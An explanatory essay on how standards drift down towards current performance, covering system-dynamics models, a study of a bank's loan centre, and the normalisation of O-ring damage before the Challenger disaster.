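# Drift to low performance: how standards are redefined to match current behaviour

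## What drift to low performance is

Drift to low performance happens when people lower a standard towards current performance, which removes the shortfall that would have pushed them to improve. It occurs in businesses, public services, government budgets and private habits. The idea belongs to system dynamics, a school of modelling founded by Jay Forrester at MIT that uses feedback loops to explain change over time.

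Donella Meadows (1991), a scientist of that school and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, explained the pattern to newspaper readers that August, using the example of polluted beaches. The previous summer, US authorities had closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers away at least 1,400 times because of pollution. The number of closings in a state was a poor guide to how clean its water was. New York declared 311 and kept three beaches shut all summer, while Maryland declared none because it did not close beaches. National standards for closure had been suggested, but Meadows objected that this was a proposal to "standardize the definition of pollution" and that nobody was proposing to clean the water. She wrote that Americans would once have been outraged to find any sewage on a beach, and now they asked for a uniform warning when it was there.

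She saw the same drift in the federal budget. A deficit of $100 billion had once seemed shameful enough to bring down an administration, but one of more than $300 billion now drew almost no comment. President Bush had also just replaced a goal of "no net loss" of wetlands with a declaration that the country could lose a third of those that remained.

The beach proposal is a debatable example of the pattern. A national closure rule would have made the states' figures comparable, and it might well have forced Maryland to close beaches that it kept open. But by Meadows' account, the aim behind the rule had slipped, and no closure rule could restore that. The column also relies on examples and recollection, with no measurements of what people expected in any given year.

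### The mechanism in a heated room

A room with a thermostat has every part of the mechanism. The dial setting, say 18°C, is the standard, meaning the level of performance that an actor aims at or has to meet. System-dynamics writers usually call this the "goal". The temperature of the room is the performance. The difference between the dial setting and the thermometer reading is the gap, which turns the furnace on. As the room warms, the gap shrinks and the heat tails off. A feedback loop that works to reduce a gap is a balancing loop. Heat takes time to arrive, and the interval between an action and its effect is a delay.

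Meadows (2009) simulates such a room in *Thinking in Systems*, with the outside air at 10°C. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. In her equations it settles at about 17.3°C, a little below its setting, because the furnace is always replacing heat that has already leaked away.

The example can be extended beyond her book. The householder gets tired of the mismatch and turns the dial down to the thermometer reading each time the room settles. This closes the gap at once, but the furnace then supplies less heat while the leak continues, so the room settles at a lower temperature. It reaches 16.6°C after the first reset, 16.0°C after the second and about 13°C after the ninth. If he keeps going, the room ends up as cold as the street. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Savings grow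 through the same kind of loop, because a larger balance earns more interest.

Drift requires both a standard that follows performance and something that lowers performance when nobody is working against it. In a perfectly insulated room, turning the thermostat down to the current temperature would leave the temperature unchanged, because no heat would leak out. Most things people set standards for decline without upkeep, as when skills fade, machines wear out or trained staff leave.

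### Meadows' account, step by step

In her chapter on what she calls system traps, Meadows starts from an ordinary balancing loop, which by itself should cause no problems. An actor (her examples include the British government, a hospital, a school administrator and a jogger) has a desired level of performance, compares it with the actual level and acts on the difference.

She then separates actual performance from perceived performance. Performance varies from week to week, and she argues that the actor believes bad news more readily than good. The actor dismisses good results as flukes and remembers bad ones, and so thinks things are worse than they are. The standard then slides towards this perception. "Well, that's about all you can expect," people tell themselves, or they observe that things are not much worse than last year. A lower standard leaves a smaller gap, which calls for less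 correction, so performance falls further and the actor perceives the fall. The balancing loop is still there, but the reinforcing loop now overwhelms it. Meadows' own jogging target fell this way from six miles to four, then two, then none.

A bias towards bad news does harm only when the standard follows perceived performance. If the standard stayed fixed, the bias would be useful, because an actor who underrated present performance would see a larger gap and work harder. This reading fits Meadows' summary of the trap, in which letting past performance influence standards sets up the loop, "especially" where there is a negative bias.

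Drift can also start with the opposite error, when managers think performance is better than it is. *Drifting Goals* (isee systems, 2016) simulates a software project at an imaginary company where managers count work as done before anyone has found the mistakes in it. The product looks finished in month 33 and the company ships it, although only 80% of the work is sound. The managers think the lapse will happen only once. Then customers complain, sales suffer, and pressure grows to release the next version quickly. Meanwhile, staff get used to the lower quality, and the standard drops without anyone deciding to lower it.

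The speed of the decline also matters. Meadows says a sudden plunge would prompt an agitated effort to correct it, whereas a slow decline erodes people's memory of how good things used to be, or their belief that they ever were. One of the pattern's other names is therefore the "boiled frog syndrome", after the tale that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in cool water as it is heated to boiling. Meadows repeats the tale but says she does not know whether it is true. Peter Senge, a management writer from the same MIT group, applied it to companies. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden* reports his view that a firm that would react with great alarm to a sudden 5% drop in market share will quietly adapt to losing 0.5% a year for ten years, about the same loss overall.

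Meadows's other alternative name, "eroding goals", belongs to the vocabulary of "systems archetypes", which are standard diagrams of problems that recur in many settings. According to The Systems Thinker's *“Positive” Systems Archetypes*, Senge, Jennifer Kemeny and Michael Goodman developed the set in the mid-1980s from Forrester's research. isee systems credits Senge's book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) with formally identifying the eroding goals archetype, which management writers mostly call "drifting goals".

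### Why lowering the standard is so tempting

Management writers in this tradition draw the pattern as two balancing loops, whereas Meadows stresses the reinforcing loop. The actor can close the gap by improving performance or by lowering the standard. According to The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals*, corrective action may take anything from minutes to years to show results, while lowering the standard closes the gap immediately. The pressure to lower it builds the longer the gap lasts. An eight-week delivery delay that a company once found intolerable thus becomes its accepted target.

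According to The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, correcting performance also takes money and attention, is not guaranteed to work, and requires admitting that something is wrong, which in most organisations leads to a search for someone to blame. Lowering the standard avoids that search. Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, likewise conclude that decision makers resort to lowering the goal as a quick fix.

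Lowering a standard is not always a mistake. The Systems Thinker allows that a goal may have been wrong from the start, or that circumstances may call for flexibility, and calls telling such adjustments from erosion "the key challenge". The two can feel identical to people inside an organisation, since they will usually describe erosion as a needed correction too.

### Two remedies

To escape the drift, Meadows suggests either keeping the standard absolute regardless of performance, or setting it by the best past results and treating the worst as temporary setbacks. The second remedy keeps the loop but reverses its direction. A good result raises the standard, which opens a new gap and prompts more work. Meadows wrote that she might have been running marathons if she had set her expectations by her best days.

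The first remedy, an absolute standard, lasts only as long as the people who can amend it want it to. In the 1980s Congress tried to set one by law. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set targets for reducing the federal deficit and imposed automatic spending cuts if the government missed them, so that the standard would not be subject to the bargaining that kept producing deficits. By July 1990 Senator Rudman, one of the law's sponsors, was suggesting that the targets might change if a major deficit reduction came with the change. The Systems Thinker interprets this as putting the targets back into that bargaining.

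Setting standards by the best past result has a different weakness. The best result usually owes something to luck, so an actor who takes it as the norm will miss it most of the time, and the persistent gap builds pressure to lower the standard. Meadows does not discuss this. She does concede that people can learn from systems thinking to keep standards absolute, but that actually keeping them absolute is harder and is up to them.

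### What competition adds

In Meadows' account, the drifting actor mostly measures itself against its own past, and rivals appear in an excuse, "everybody else is having trouble too". Rivals play a larger part in a story from her column, about a car repair shop whose superb mechanics and fair prices attract more customers than it can serve. The shop raises prices and hires, but has no time to pick good mechanics or train them, and waiting times keep growing. Quality falls until the shop is no better than its competitors, and then the surplus customers leave and the overload ends. The story does not involve the owner's standards. The competitors' level matters because that is where the decline stops driving more customers away.

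A firm's decline can also go unnoticed when its rivals are declining too. *Systems Principles for Leadership* (Senge, 1985) describes a firm whose sales staff win more orders than its factory can fill. Customers should notice the late deliveries and go elsewhere, signalling that the firm needs more capacity. But if delivery times are lengthening throughout the industry, "eroding industry standards" may mask the firm's shortfall, and that signal may come late or not at all.

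Meadows treats rivalry as a separate trap, which she calls escalation. Each actor sets its goal by the other's perceived state and tries to outdo it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with weapons. Escalation usually goes upwards, but in a price war it goes downwards, as each firm undercuts the other until both are losing money and neither can easily back out. A jogger can stop drifting alone by deciding on six miles and sticking to it. A firm in a price war can refuse to compete, which Meadows thinks can work if the firm is determined and can survive its competitor's short-term advantage. Otherwise the parties have to negotiate limits. In her discussion of shared resources, she borrows the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase for such arrangements, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and notes that they still need penalties for the occasional party that will not cooperate.

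People can therefore tie a standard to three things, and a bad spell affects the standard differently in each case.

| What the standard is tied to | Example | What a bad spell does to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level | 18°C on the dial; "no net loss" of wetlands | Nothing, unless someone rewrites it |
| The actor's own past | Meadows' jogging | Lowers it, and the lower standard invites the next bad spell |
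| Rivals' conduct | Prices in a price war | Little if the rivals hold steady; it falls when they fall |

A company's quality target may respond to its customers, its competitors and its own tired staff at the same time. An article in The Systems Thinker argues that the relative strength of these influences determines whether quality drifts up, drifts down or oscillates. It also argues that goals set outside the system drift less. This is plausible for a customer's requirement or a law, but much less so for a competitor's performance, which can decline along with the company's own.

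### Four views of falling standards

Modellers have since written Meadows' explanation, that past performance sets the standard, as equations and tested it in a bank. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes drift to the working group, whose members come to accept departures from their own rules because each one seems to do no harm. She calls this the normalization of deviance. Others argue that an actor lowers its standard because competitors have lowered theirs or may be about to. Some argue that a fall in standards is not necessarily a fault, because standards written in ignorance ought to change as people learn. On this view, the difficulty is to tell revision from drift.

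Accounts of drift disagree about its cause, and much of their disagreement about blame follows from that. A group that has stopped noticing its own departures from a rule is in a different moral position from a company that openly relaxes a rule because its rivals have none, and both differ from a regulator correcting a limit that was too strict. The accounts also disagree about whether a lowered standard can go back up. Meadows thought that the loop could run in reverse, but she also wrote that a slide is hard to stop once people no longer believe that the old level is possible. A third disagreement is about who has to act. An actor whose standard follows its own past performance can fix the problem alone, but when the standard follows rivals, a single actor that holds firm may only lose ground, so the rivals have to act together or someone has to bind them all. The question of who has to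 act has become pressing for the safety policies of AI companies.

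## The view that standards fall because past performance sets them

System-dynamics modellers were using the phrase "drift to low performance" long before Meadows' book came out. Forrester (1970), in *Social Systems Analysis*, a report for the Science Council of Canada, warned that social systems have this tendency, but he meant something broader than she did. In his account, governments respond to each pressure with a law or policy that brings relief for a few years and makes matters worse later. They respond to the new trouble in the same way, until the whole system works badly. For example, cities build highways to shorten journeys and get more traffic. This can happen without anyone lowering a target, as long as the people in charge care more about the next few years than the next few decades. Forrester thought that short terms in office encouraged them to.

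He hopefully concluded that a system that has drifted is not the best possible by any measure, so people should be able to improve it in some respects without giving anything up in others. His example was a company with low profits and too little capacity to meet its orders, which could fix both by raising its prices. He based this expectation on his models, not on a survey of organisations that had tried it.

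Meadows' narrower pattern appears in the same report as a question: "What keeps goals from collapsing under stress?" Forrester noted that modellers had already built simulations of how goals form and how tradition affects decisions. He had built one himself in 1968, the "market growth model", which *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment* traces to his experience advising young technology firms around Boston. In that model, a firm expands its factory when customers wait longer for delivery than the firm thinks they should. Forrester could hold the firm's delivery goal constant or let it follow the delivery times the firm had grown used to. If the goal follows, longer waits come to seem normal, the pressure to expand fades, and the firm loses orders it could have filled.

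Senge and his colleagues turned the modelling into a lesson for managers, with cases from business. One of these, in The Systems Thinker's *Using “Drifting Goals” to Keep Your Eye on the Vision*, concerns Tater Tots, the fried potato snack made by Heinz's Ore-Ida brand. According to a 1989 article in *Business Week*, the chunky insides had turned to mashed potato over the years and the coating had lost its crispness. When the product fell short of Ore-Ida's quality standard, the company should have bought new equipment or better ingredients, but the standard had slipped over such a long time that nobody saw a problem.

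Quality in such cases swings widely from month to month, while the goal stays level for a time and then drops a little. As another article in The Systems Thinker points out, this hides the long-term trend, because bad months are followed by better ones. But the Ore-Ida story is reconstructed from a magazine article, without a record of the company's standard in any year. It also leaves open how fast a standard falls under given conditions and whether the fall ever stops, which are questions that need numbers to answer.

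### The smallest model

Two quantities are enough. Let P be an organisation's performance and S its standard, both starting at 100. Performance would drop by 2 points a month if nobody did anything about it. People respond to the gap between S and P by working to close it, with an adjustment time of 5 months. An adjustment time is how long a quantity takes to close about 63% of the distance to the value it is moving towards. In practice it means that people close a fifth of the current gap each month:

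Monthly change in P = (S − P)/5 − 2

Suppose first that the standard stays at 100 whatever happens. Performance slips until the gap reaches 10, which is large enough to prompt 2 points of correction a month, and then settles at 90. The organisation never meets its standard, but it stops getting worse.

Now let the standard move towards performance, with an adjustment time of 20 months:

Monthly change in S = (P − S)/20

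The gap opens as before, but now both people's work and the falling standard narrow it, and it settles at 8 points. A gap of that size prompts only 1.6 points of correction a month against a loss of 2, so performance falls by 0.4 points a month. The standard falls by a twentieth of the gap each month, which is also 0.4 points, so the gap stays the same and both keep falling.

The organisation that is getting worse therefore has the smaller shortfall. After five years it misses its target by 8 points, while the organisation with the fixed standard misses by 10. An executive who compared their shortfalls would prefer the declining organisation, although its performance is about 20 points lower.

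A compromise is to set the standard halfway between the original 100 and current performance. The standard then stops falling at 90 and performance at 80, because the gap must again reach 10 before correction matches the loss.

| How people set the standard | Performance after 1 year | Performance after 5 years | Gap they see after 5 years | Where performance ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 90 |
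| Half on 100, half on current performance | 90.0 | 83.3 | 9.6 | 80 |
| Wholly on current performance | 89.1 | 69.6 | 8.0 | Keeps falling |

After a year the three organisations are less than two points apart, which ordinary monthly variation would easily hide. By the time the differences are clear, people in the drifting organisation have spent years with a target that looked sensible to them.

When people get used to current performance more quickly, they seem to be doing better but decline faster. If the standard took 5 months to adjust instead of 20, the gap would settle at only 5 points, but the decline would speed up to a full point a month. Halving the monthly loss halves the rate of decline.

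The model's loss stays at 2 points a month however bad performance gets, so performance in the drifting case reaches zero after about twenty years. Real declines usually trigger a response, such as customers leaving or a regulator stepping in. The model also leaves out rivals. Adding a second firm whose standard depends on the first firm's conduct changes the result, and that case belongs to the view that competition sets standards.

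### What happens when people plan for upkeep

The endless fall in the smallest model depends on the assumption that people work only in response to a shortfall. They do nothing in advance about the 2 points they lose every month, so they have to fall behind before they act.

*A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, by Yaman Barlas and Hakan Yasarcan, simulates an improvement programme, such as a company training its staff to raise customer satisfaction. Managers announce a target, and participants accept it at first because they have no record to compare it with. As the weeks pass, they judge what they can do by what they have been doing. Barlas and Yasarcan, following Forrester, call this "traditional performance". The participants' own unannounced target then drifts towards that level.

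Work on this subject repeatedly distinguishes the stated standard, which is the level in the written rule, from the standard in use, which is the level people apply. When Barlas and Yasarcan let tradition fully determine the standard in use, it collapsed towards past performance and the programme failed, although the stated standard never changed.

They then gave the stated standard and tradition equal weight, as in the compromise above. The standard in use dropped sharply at first but eventually returned to the stated level. In the smallest model, the same rule permanently lowers the standard by 10 points. The results differ because people decide how much work to do in different ways. Barlas and Yasarcan's participants first do enough to replace what they expect to lose, then add effort to close the gap. Since upkeep no longer depends on performance falling below the standard, performance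 can reach the standard in use, and the weight on the stated standard can raise both again.

This gives an organisation a remedy that does not involve its standards. If it budgets for maintenance, training and replacement staff as a routine cost, without waiting for a shortfall to justify them, it removes the steady pressure that drives drift. But the organisation has to know how much it is losing. Barlas and Yasarcan let their participants estimate the loss with a delay. In a software team or a hospital, the loss may become visible only after the shortfall does.

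### Why bad spells can leave a permanent mark

Even an organisation that plans for upkeep has bad spells. Suppose that one plans for it perfectly and is performing at its standard of 100 when a flu epidemic keeps half the staff at home and performance drops to 80. With the same adjustment times as before, people close a fifth of the gap each month through work, while the standard falls by a twentieth of it. Performance therefore rises four points for every point that the standard falls, and the two meet at 96, leaving the standard 4 points lower than it was before the flu.

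If the standard adjusts equally fast in both directions, good spells can restore the lost points. A good spell that lifts performance by 20 points will raise the standard by 4, and over many years the good and bad spells roughly cancel. But if the standard falls after bad performance and doesn't rise after good performance, the lost points are never restored. Five such epidemics would lower the standard to 80, however many good months came between them. Asymmetric adjustment means that the standard falls faster than it rises.

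Drift can thus occur without steady pressure on performance. Ordinary fluctuations are enough if people adjust their standards after bad results but not after good ones. Meadows thought they do, because they dismiss good results as flukes. The bias she describes is in how people perceive their performance, whereas the asymmetry here is in how they respond to it, and this asymmetry would affect even people who knew their results exactly.

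### The lending centre

The most detailed evidence on whether people adjust their standards in this way comes from a bank. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) describes a study of a centre that handled consumer loans for NatWest, one of the largest banks in Britain. Oliva and Sterman interviewed and observed people at the centre, collected its records, and used weekly data from 1994 and 1995 to estimate how staff responded to pressure. They then built these responses into a simulation.

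They chose a service business because they expected drift to be worse there. A factory can build up stock in quiet weeks and check each product before it leaves. A loan officer produces the service while the customer is consuming it, so it can't be stocked, and the quality of a conversation about a loan is hard to measure. Service also depends mostly on people's time. When customers need more hours than the staff have, the business has to adjust within days, but hiring and training new staff takes months.

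Staff can clear a backlog by working longer or by spending less time on each customer. Both responses are balancing loops, and the second is the corner-cutting loop. A shorter conversation still produces a loan decision, so the harm is hard to see that day.

When staff cut corners for a busy fortnight, the time they think a customer deserves moves towards the time they have been giving. This is the goal-erosion loop. The fortnight would do little lasting damage if staff then returned to their old pace. Once the shorter conversation has become the standard, however, the same number of customers seems to need less work, so the pressure eases even though the centre has no more staff.

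Oliva and Sterman call the third loop, which runs through the managers, false learning. Managers decide how many people to employ based partly on how long each loan takes. When staff handle loans faster under pressure, the figures look like a gain in productivity. Managers conclude that the centre needs fewer people and hire less, so the pressure that made staff cut corners never goes away. The managers make this mistake while measuring performance carefully, and measuring it more often and acting on the results faster would make it worse.

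Real learning would look the same in those figures, since experienced staff do get quicker. Sales are one way to tell learning from falling standards. Oliva and Sterman estimated that a 4.1% lower standard implied about 50% lower expected loan sales. If that is even roughly right, the time saved was very expensive, and managers who saw only the saving were misreading their own business. The relationship is surprisingly steep, and its size would need confirming at other banks before anyone relied on it.

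When staff spent less time on customers than their standard called for, the standard fell towards the time they actually spent, with an estimated adjustment time of about 19 weeks. When they spent more, the estimated adjustment time was effectively infinite, meaning that the standard did not rise. At these rates, giving customers 5% less time than the standard for a quarter of a year would lower the standard by about 2.5%.

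In simulation, the erosion averaged 3.1% a year. On a loan that takes an hour, that is a loss of less than two minutes a year, which nobody would remark on, but over ten years it adds up to more than a quarter of the time.

Oliva and Sterman concluded that temporary imbalances between demand and capacity can permanently erode service standards and reduce revenue. That conclusion fits the arithmetic of the flu epidemic, where the standard stays lower after the shock ends. At a centre like this one, a busy month goes on costing money for years, although managers usually treat the cost as ending with the month.

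### How much an outside standard helps

Meadows' first remedy was to keep standards absolute, and Oliva and Sterman tested something close to it. In their comparison runs, the centre's standard fell by 1.28% a year. They then gave staff an outside standard, set at the level of service that would fully satisfy customers, and weighted it equally with the staff's own past practice. The centre's standard kept falling, but by 0.77% a year. Only an outside standard set above full satisfaction reversed the decline.

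On those figures, the outside standard removed about two-fifths of the erosion, so the centre would lose about 7% of its standard over ten years instead of 12%. That reduction is useful, but a manager who expected a customer-satisfaction target to end the erosion would be disappointed.

The smallest model helps to explain why the target has to be so high. Staff who weigh an outside standard and their own past performance equally will aim halfway between the two, and their past performance is always lower. If performance always falls 10 points short of the aim, an outside standard of 100 produces an aim of only 90. The organisation has to announce a standard of 110 to get people to aim at 100, and 120 to get them to perform at 100.

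The less weight people give to the outside standard, the further above the desired level it has to be set. If the standard counts for a quarter of their aim, an organisation that wants them to aim for 100 has to announce 130. If it counts for a tenth, the organisation has to announce 190.

The advice to hold standards fixed therefore needs a qualification. A fixed written standard prevents drift only as far as people apply it. A company can leave its written rule unchanged for a decade while the standard its staff work to falls a little every year, so the unchanged rule doesn't prove that nothing has slipped. Fixing the rule is still better than letting it follow performance, since giving it even half weight limits how far standards fall in the smallest model and slows the fall in Oliva and Sterman's. But the weight people give the rule matters as much as where it is set, and that weight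 depends on things like inspections, pay, promotion and whether managers take the rule seriously when the office is busy.

### Standards that people give up on

Announcing 130 in order to get 100 may make people stop believing in the number. Barlas and Yasarcan included this effect in their simulations, and their results count against the simplest form of Meadows' advice.

In the model, an improvement programme starts with performance at 100 and a deadline 200 days away. Participants compare the time they would need to reach the target at full effort with the time they have left. They stay fully motivated as long as the work would take no more than about 70% of the remaining time. Beyond that they start to lose motivation, and they give up completely when it would take about twice the remaining time. As they lose motivation, they work less hard and give less weight to the stated target and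 more to their own past performance.

With a target of 750, the work would take about 130 of the 200 days. The standard in use dipped early, but performance rose and reached the target. With a target of 1,000, the work would take about 180 days. That is still possible in theory, but it is enough to reduce motivation, and the gap looked increasingly hopeless as the deadline approached. Performance improved for a while, then fell until the end of the run.

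Barlas and Yasarcan next assumed that people also judge themselves over a much shorter period, by asking how near the target they could get in the next 12 days. Participants who could reach a target of 750 when they considered only the whole programme now failed at lower ones. With a target of 600, they stagnated and then gave up. With 450, they recovered between about day 50 and day 175, but gave up as time ran out. They reached the target and stayed there only when it was lowered to 400.

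The two modellers recommend that managers move the target on purpose. Managers watch the recent trend in performance and set the target where that trend would lead in up to 90 days' time. The target can never exceed the ideal of 1,000, and it always stays some distance above current performance because managers insist on at least half a point of improvement a day. Starting from an unrealistic 900, they lowered the target early on, waited for performance to pick up, and raised it again as people improved. Performance reached 500 in 200 days, compared with 400 under the best of the fixed targets with the same participants. Given 350 days it reached 750, and given 500 days it reached 1,000.

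Such a manager lowers a standard in response to poor performance, which Meadows warned against. But the scheme has two safeguards that drift lacks. The target always stays above current performance, so there is always a gap to work on. The target also rises when performance rises, whereas Oliva and Sterman's lending staff did not raise theirs when they did better. Managers in a real organisation may not be able to keep to these rules, since a struggling team will usually have reasons to be excused from the minimum rate of improvement.

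The evidence that people give up is weaker than the evidence that standards erode. Barlas and Yasarcan chose their numbers to show what the model could do, and they say that a real application would have to estimate them from data and interviews. Their result also depends heavily on a deadline. Participants in a training programme can see time running out and give up, but a bank's standard for dealing with customers or a rule on aircraft maintenance has no end date. People may still lose faith in such a standard if they never meet it, but there is no date by which they have clearly failed.

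Barlas and Yasarcan quote a 1975 passage in which Forrester listed the traps in setting goals: nobody can be sure beforehand that a goal is possible, or be sure that it is not too low or that the planned actions will lead towards it. Holding a goal fixed prevents it from eroding, but also preserves any mistake made in setting it.

### How far the evidence goes

Oliva and Sterman's study is more convincing than the anecdotes because it measures the speed of adjustment in people's actual work. But it covers only one centre over about a year, which is a short period for estimating an adjustment time. The estimate for upward movement is especially uncertain. If staff had few weeks with time to spare, the data could hardly distinguish people who never raise their standards from people who had no occasion to.

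The rates of erosion, including the 3.1% annual fall in the centre's standard over a decade, were simulated rather than observed. At a real bank, staff might have complained or a new manager might have arrived with different ideas, and a model calibrated on one year would include neither. The standard is also inferred from how long staff spent on each loan. Its downward adjustment time of 19 weeks describes how quickly staff got used to shorter conversations, but it doesn't explain why people who know the job would come to think those conversations were good enough.

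The two researchers also suggested that the same process can lock whole industries into falling service standards. They began from public concern about service in the United States and cited the American Customer Satisfaction Index for services, which was 67.7 in 1997 according to an early version of their abstract and 69.4 in 2000, five points below its 1994 level, according to the published one. A partial recovery in three years does not fit easily with an industry-wide lock. But the index is weak evidence either way, because it measures how satisfied customers are, and customers who have come to expect less may be satisfied with less.

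Later work in the same tradition has mostly extended the modelling. Bagodi and Mahanty applied the drifting-goals archetype to a decision in the Indian two-wheeler industry, again with a simulation. They found that managers who chose corrective action over lowering the goal did better in the long run, even when current performance was poor, and they advised managers to keep the long-term goal. Their conclusion agrees with Meadows, in a second industry and country. But a simulation based on this archetype already assumes that lowering the goal weakens the effort to improve. It can estimate how much this effect would harm a particular firm, but testing the assumption would require records from firms that lowered their goals and firms that did not.

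Other researchers can check the bank study's simulation, because Oliva and Sterman's model and the centre's historical data are free to download. Oliva's page for the model was updated as recently as 2022. Rerunning the model would test whether it reproduces the reported results, but testing the theory would require several years of data from a new workplace. The data would need to include a record of what staff considered good enough that did not rely on how fast they worked. Some of the years would also have to be quiet, because only then could researchers see whether the standard rose again by itself.

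## The view that standards fall because organisations get used to deviations

The models of the bank and the improvement programme quantify how fast a standard follows performance down, but they don't explain how people who know their job come to regard the lower level as good enough. Diane Vaughan gave an explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite damage to its seals until a seal failed on 28 January 1986 and seven astronauts died. By her account, nobody decided to lower the standard. When a flight came back with unexpected damage, engineers found a cause, judged the damage tolerable and wrote down their reasons. The next review started from that judgement, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step from what they had already accepted.

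Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct, because the official investigation seemed to show managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She then checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions had complied with them. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the booster rockets from 1977 to 1985, using sources that included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

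### What the seals were meant to do

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped to lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup called the secondary, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty was meant to keep burning gas away from both. The Presidential Commission, which investigated the accident in 1986 under William Rogers, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. The original standard was therefore no damage to the rings.

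In 1977, before any shuttle had flown, engineers tested a booster casing by filling it with water at high pressure. The metal at the joint bent apart, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close up. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed, and the Commission found no reply to them. Thiokol's engineers did not think the movement would cause significant problems, and a NASA committee approved the booster for flight in September 1980.

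### How damage became acceptable

Erosion first appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a joint between segments. Yet the top-level review for the next flight did not cover it, and Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system.

In 1982 new tests convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might stop sealing once the pressure in the booster passed 40% of its maximum. They reclassified the joint from "1R", where the R stood for a working backup, to "1", a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed less than a week before the next launch. Despite the stricter classification, Glynn Lunney, who had managed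 the shuttle programme, told the Commission he had gone on assuming there would be two working seals most of the time.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Marshall recorded that no remedy was required, and NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The accepted erosion had risen from none to 0.090 inches, about 5% less than the test ring had lost.

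NASA's precautions caused part of the problem. After assembly, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and NASA raised the pressure of this test so that the putty could not hide a bad ring. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them. One of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments, compared with more than half of the flights after NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the connection and used it to explain much of the damage.

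In January 1985 a shuttle flew after record cold, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past primary rings before they had sealed, a problem engineers called blow-by, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the time Marshall's 18-page briefing on the subject reached headquarters, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

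That June, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice what Thiokol had thought possible. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", meaning that the problem had to be resolved or explained before the shuttle could fly. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. He testified that he had also waived it for Challenger's last flight, but the Commission found no record of this. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that an earlier leak test at too low a pressure had probably missed a faulty ring, and that the higher pressure would detect the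 next one.

Thiokol had also tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F it kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, a ring had a fraction of a second to regain contact. Thiokol nevertheless advised headquarters in August that it was safe to keep flying while its engineers worked on a new design. In December, Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for the erosion problem to be closed, although his team had not solved it. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this listing was a clerical error.

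### Feynman and the safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He recounts that officials had noted that the erosion on the cold flight reached only a third of the ring's radius, and that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. They concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

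Feynman objected to the claim that the Shuttle's O-rings had a safety factor of three, using the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for extra weight or flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint, and it could not show how much margin was left. The formula used to predict erosion did not help, because it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as large as it predicted.

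Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found that their certification rules had weakened too. NASA had originally wanted test engines to run for twice as long as the time it was certifying. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, which removed the factor of two. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack as one. Feynman accepted that inspecting and replacing cracked blades might be safe. The example is useful because these engines had not caused a disaster, so hindsight about one did not shape the account of their history.

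### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F, according to the Presidential Commission. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

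Thiokol's managers then muted the line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol approved the launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff had tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not.

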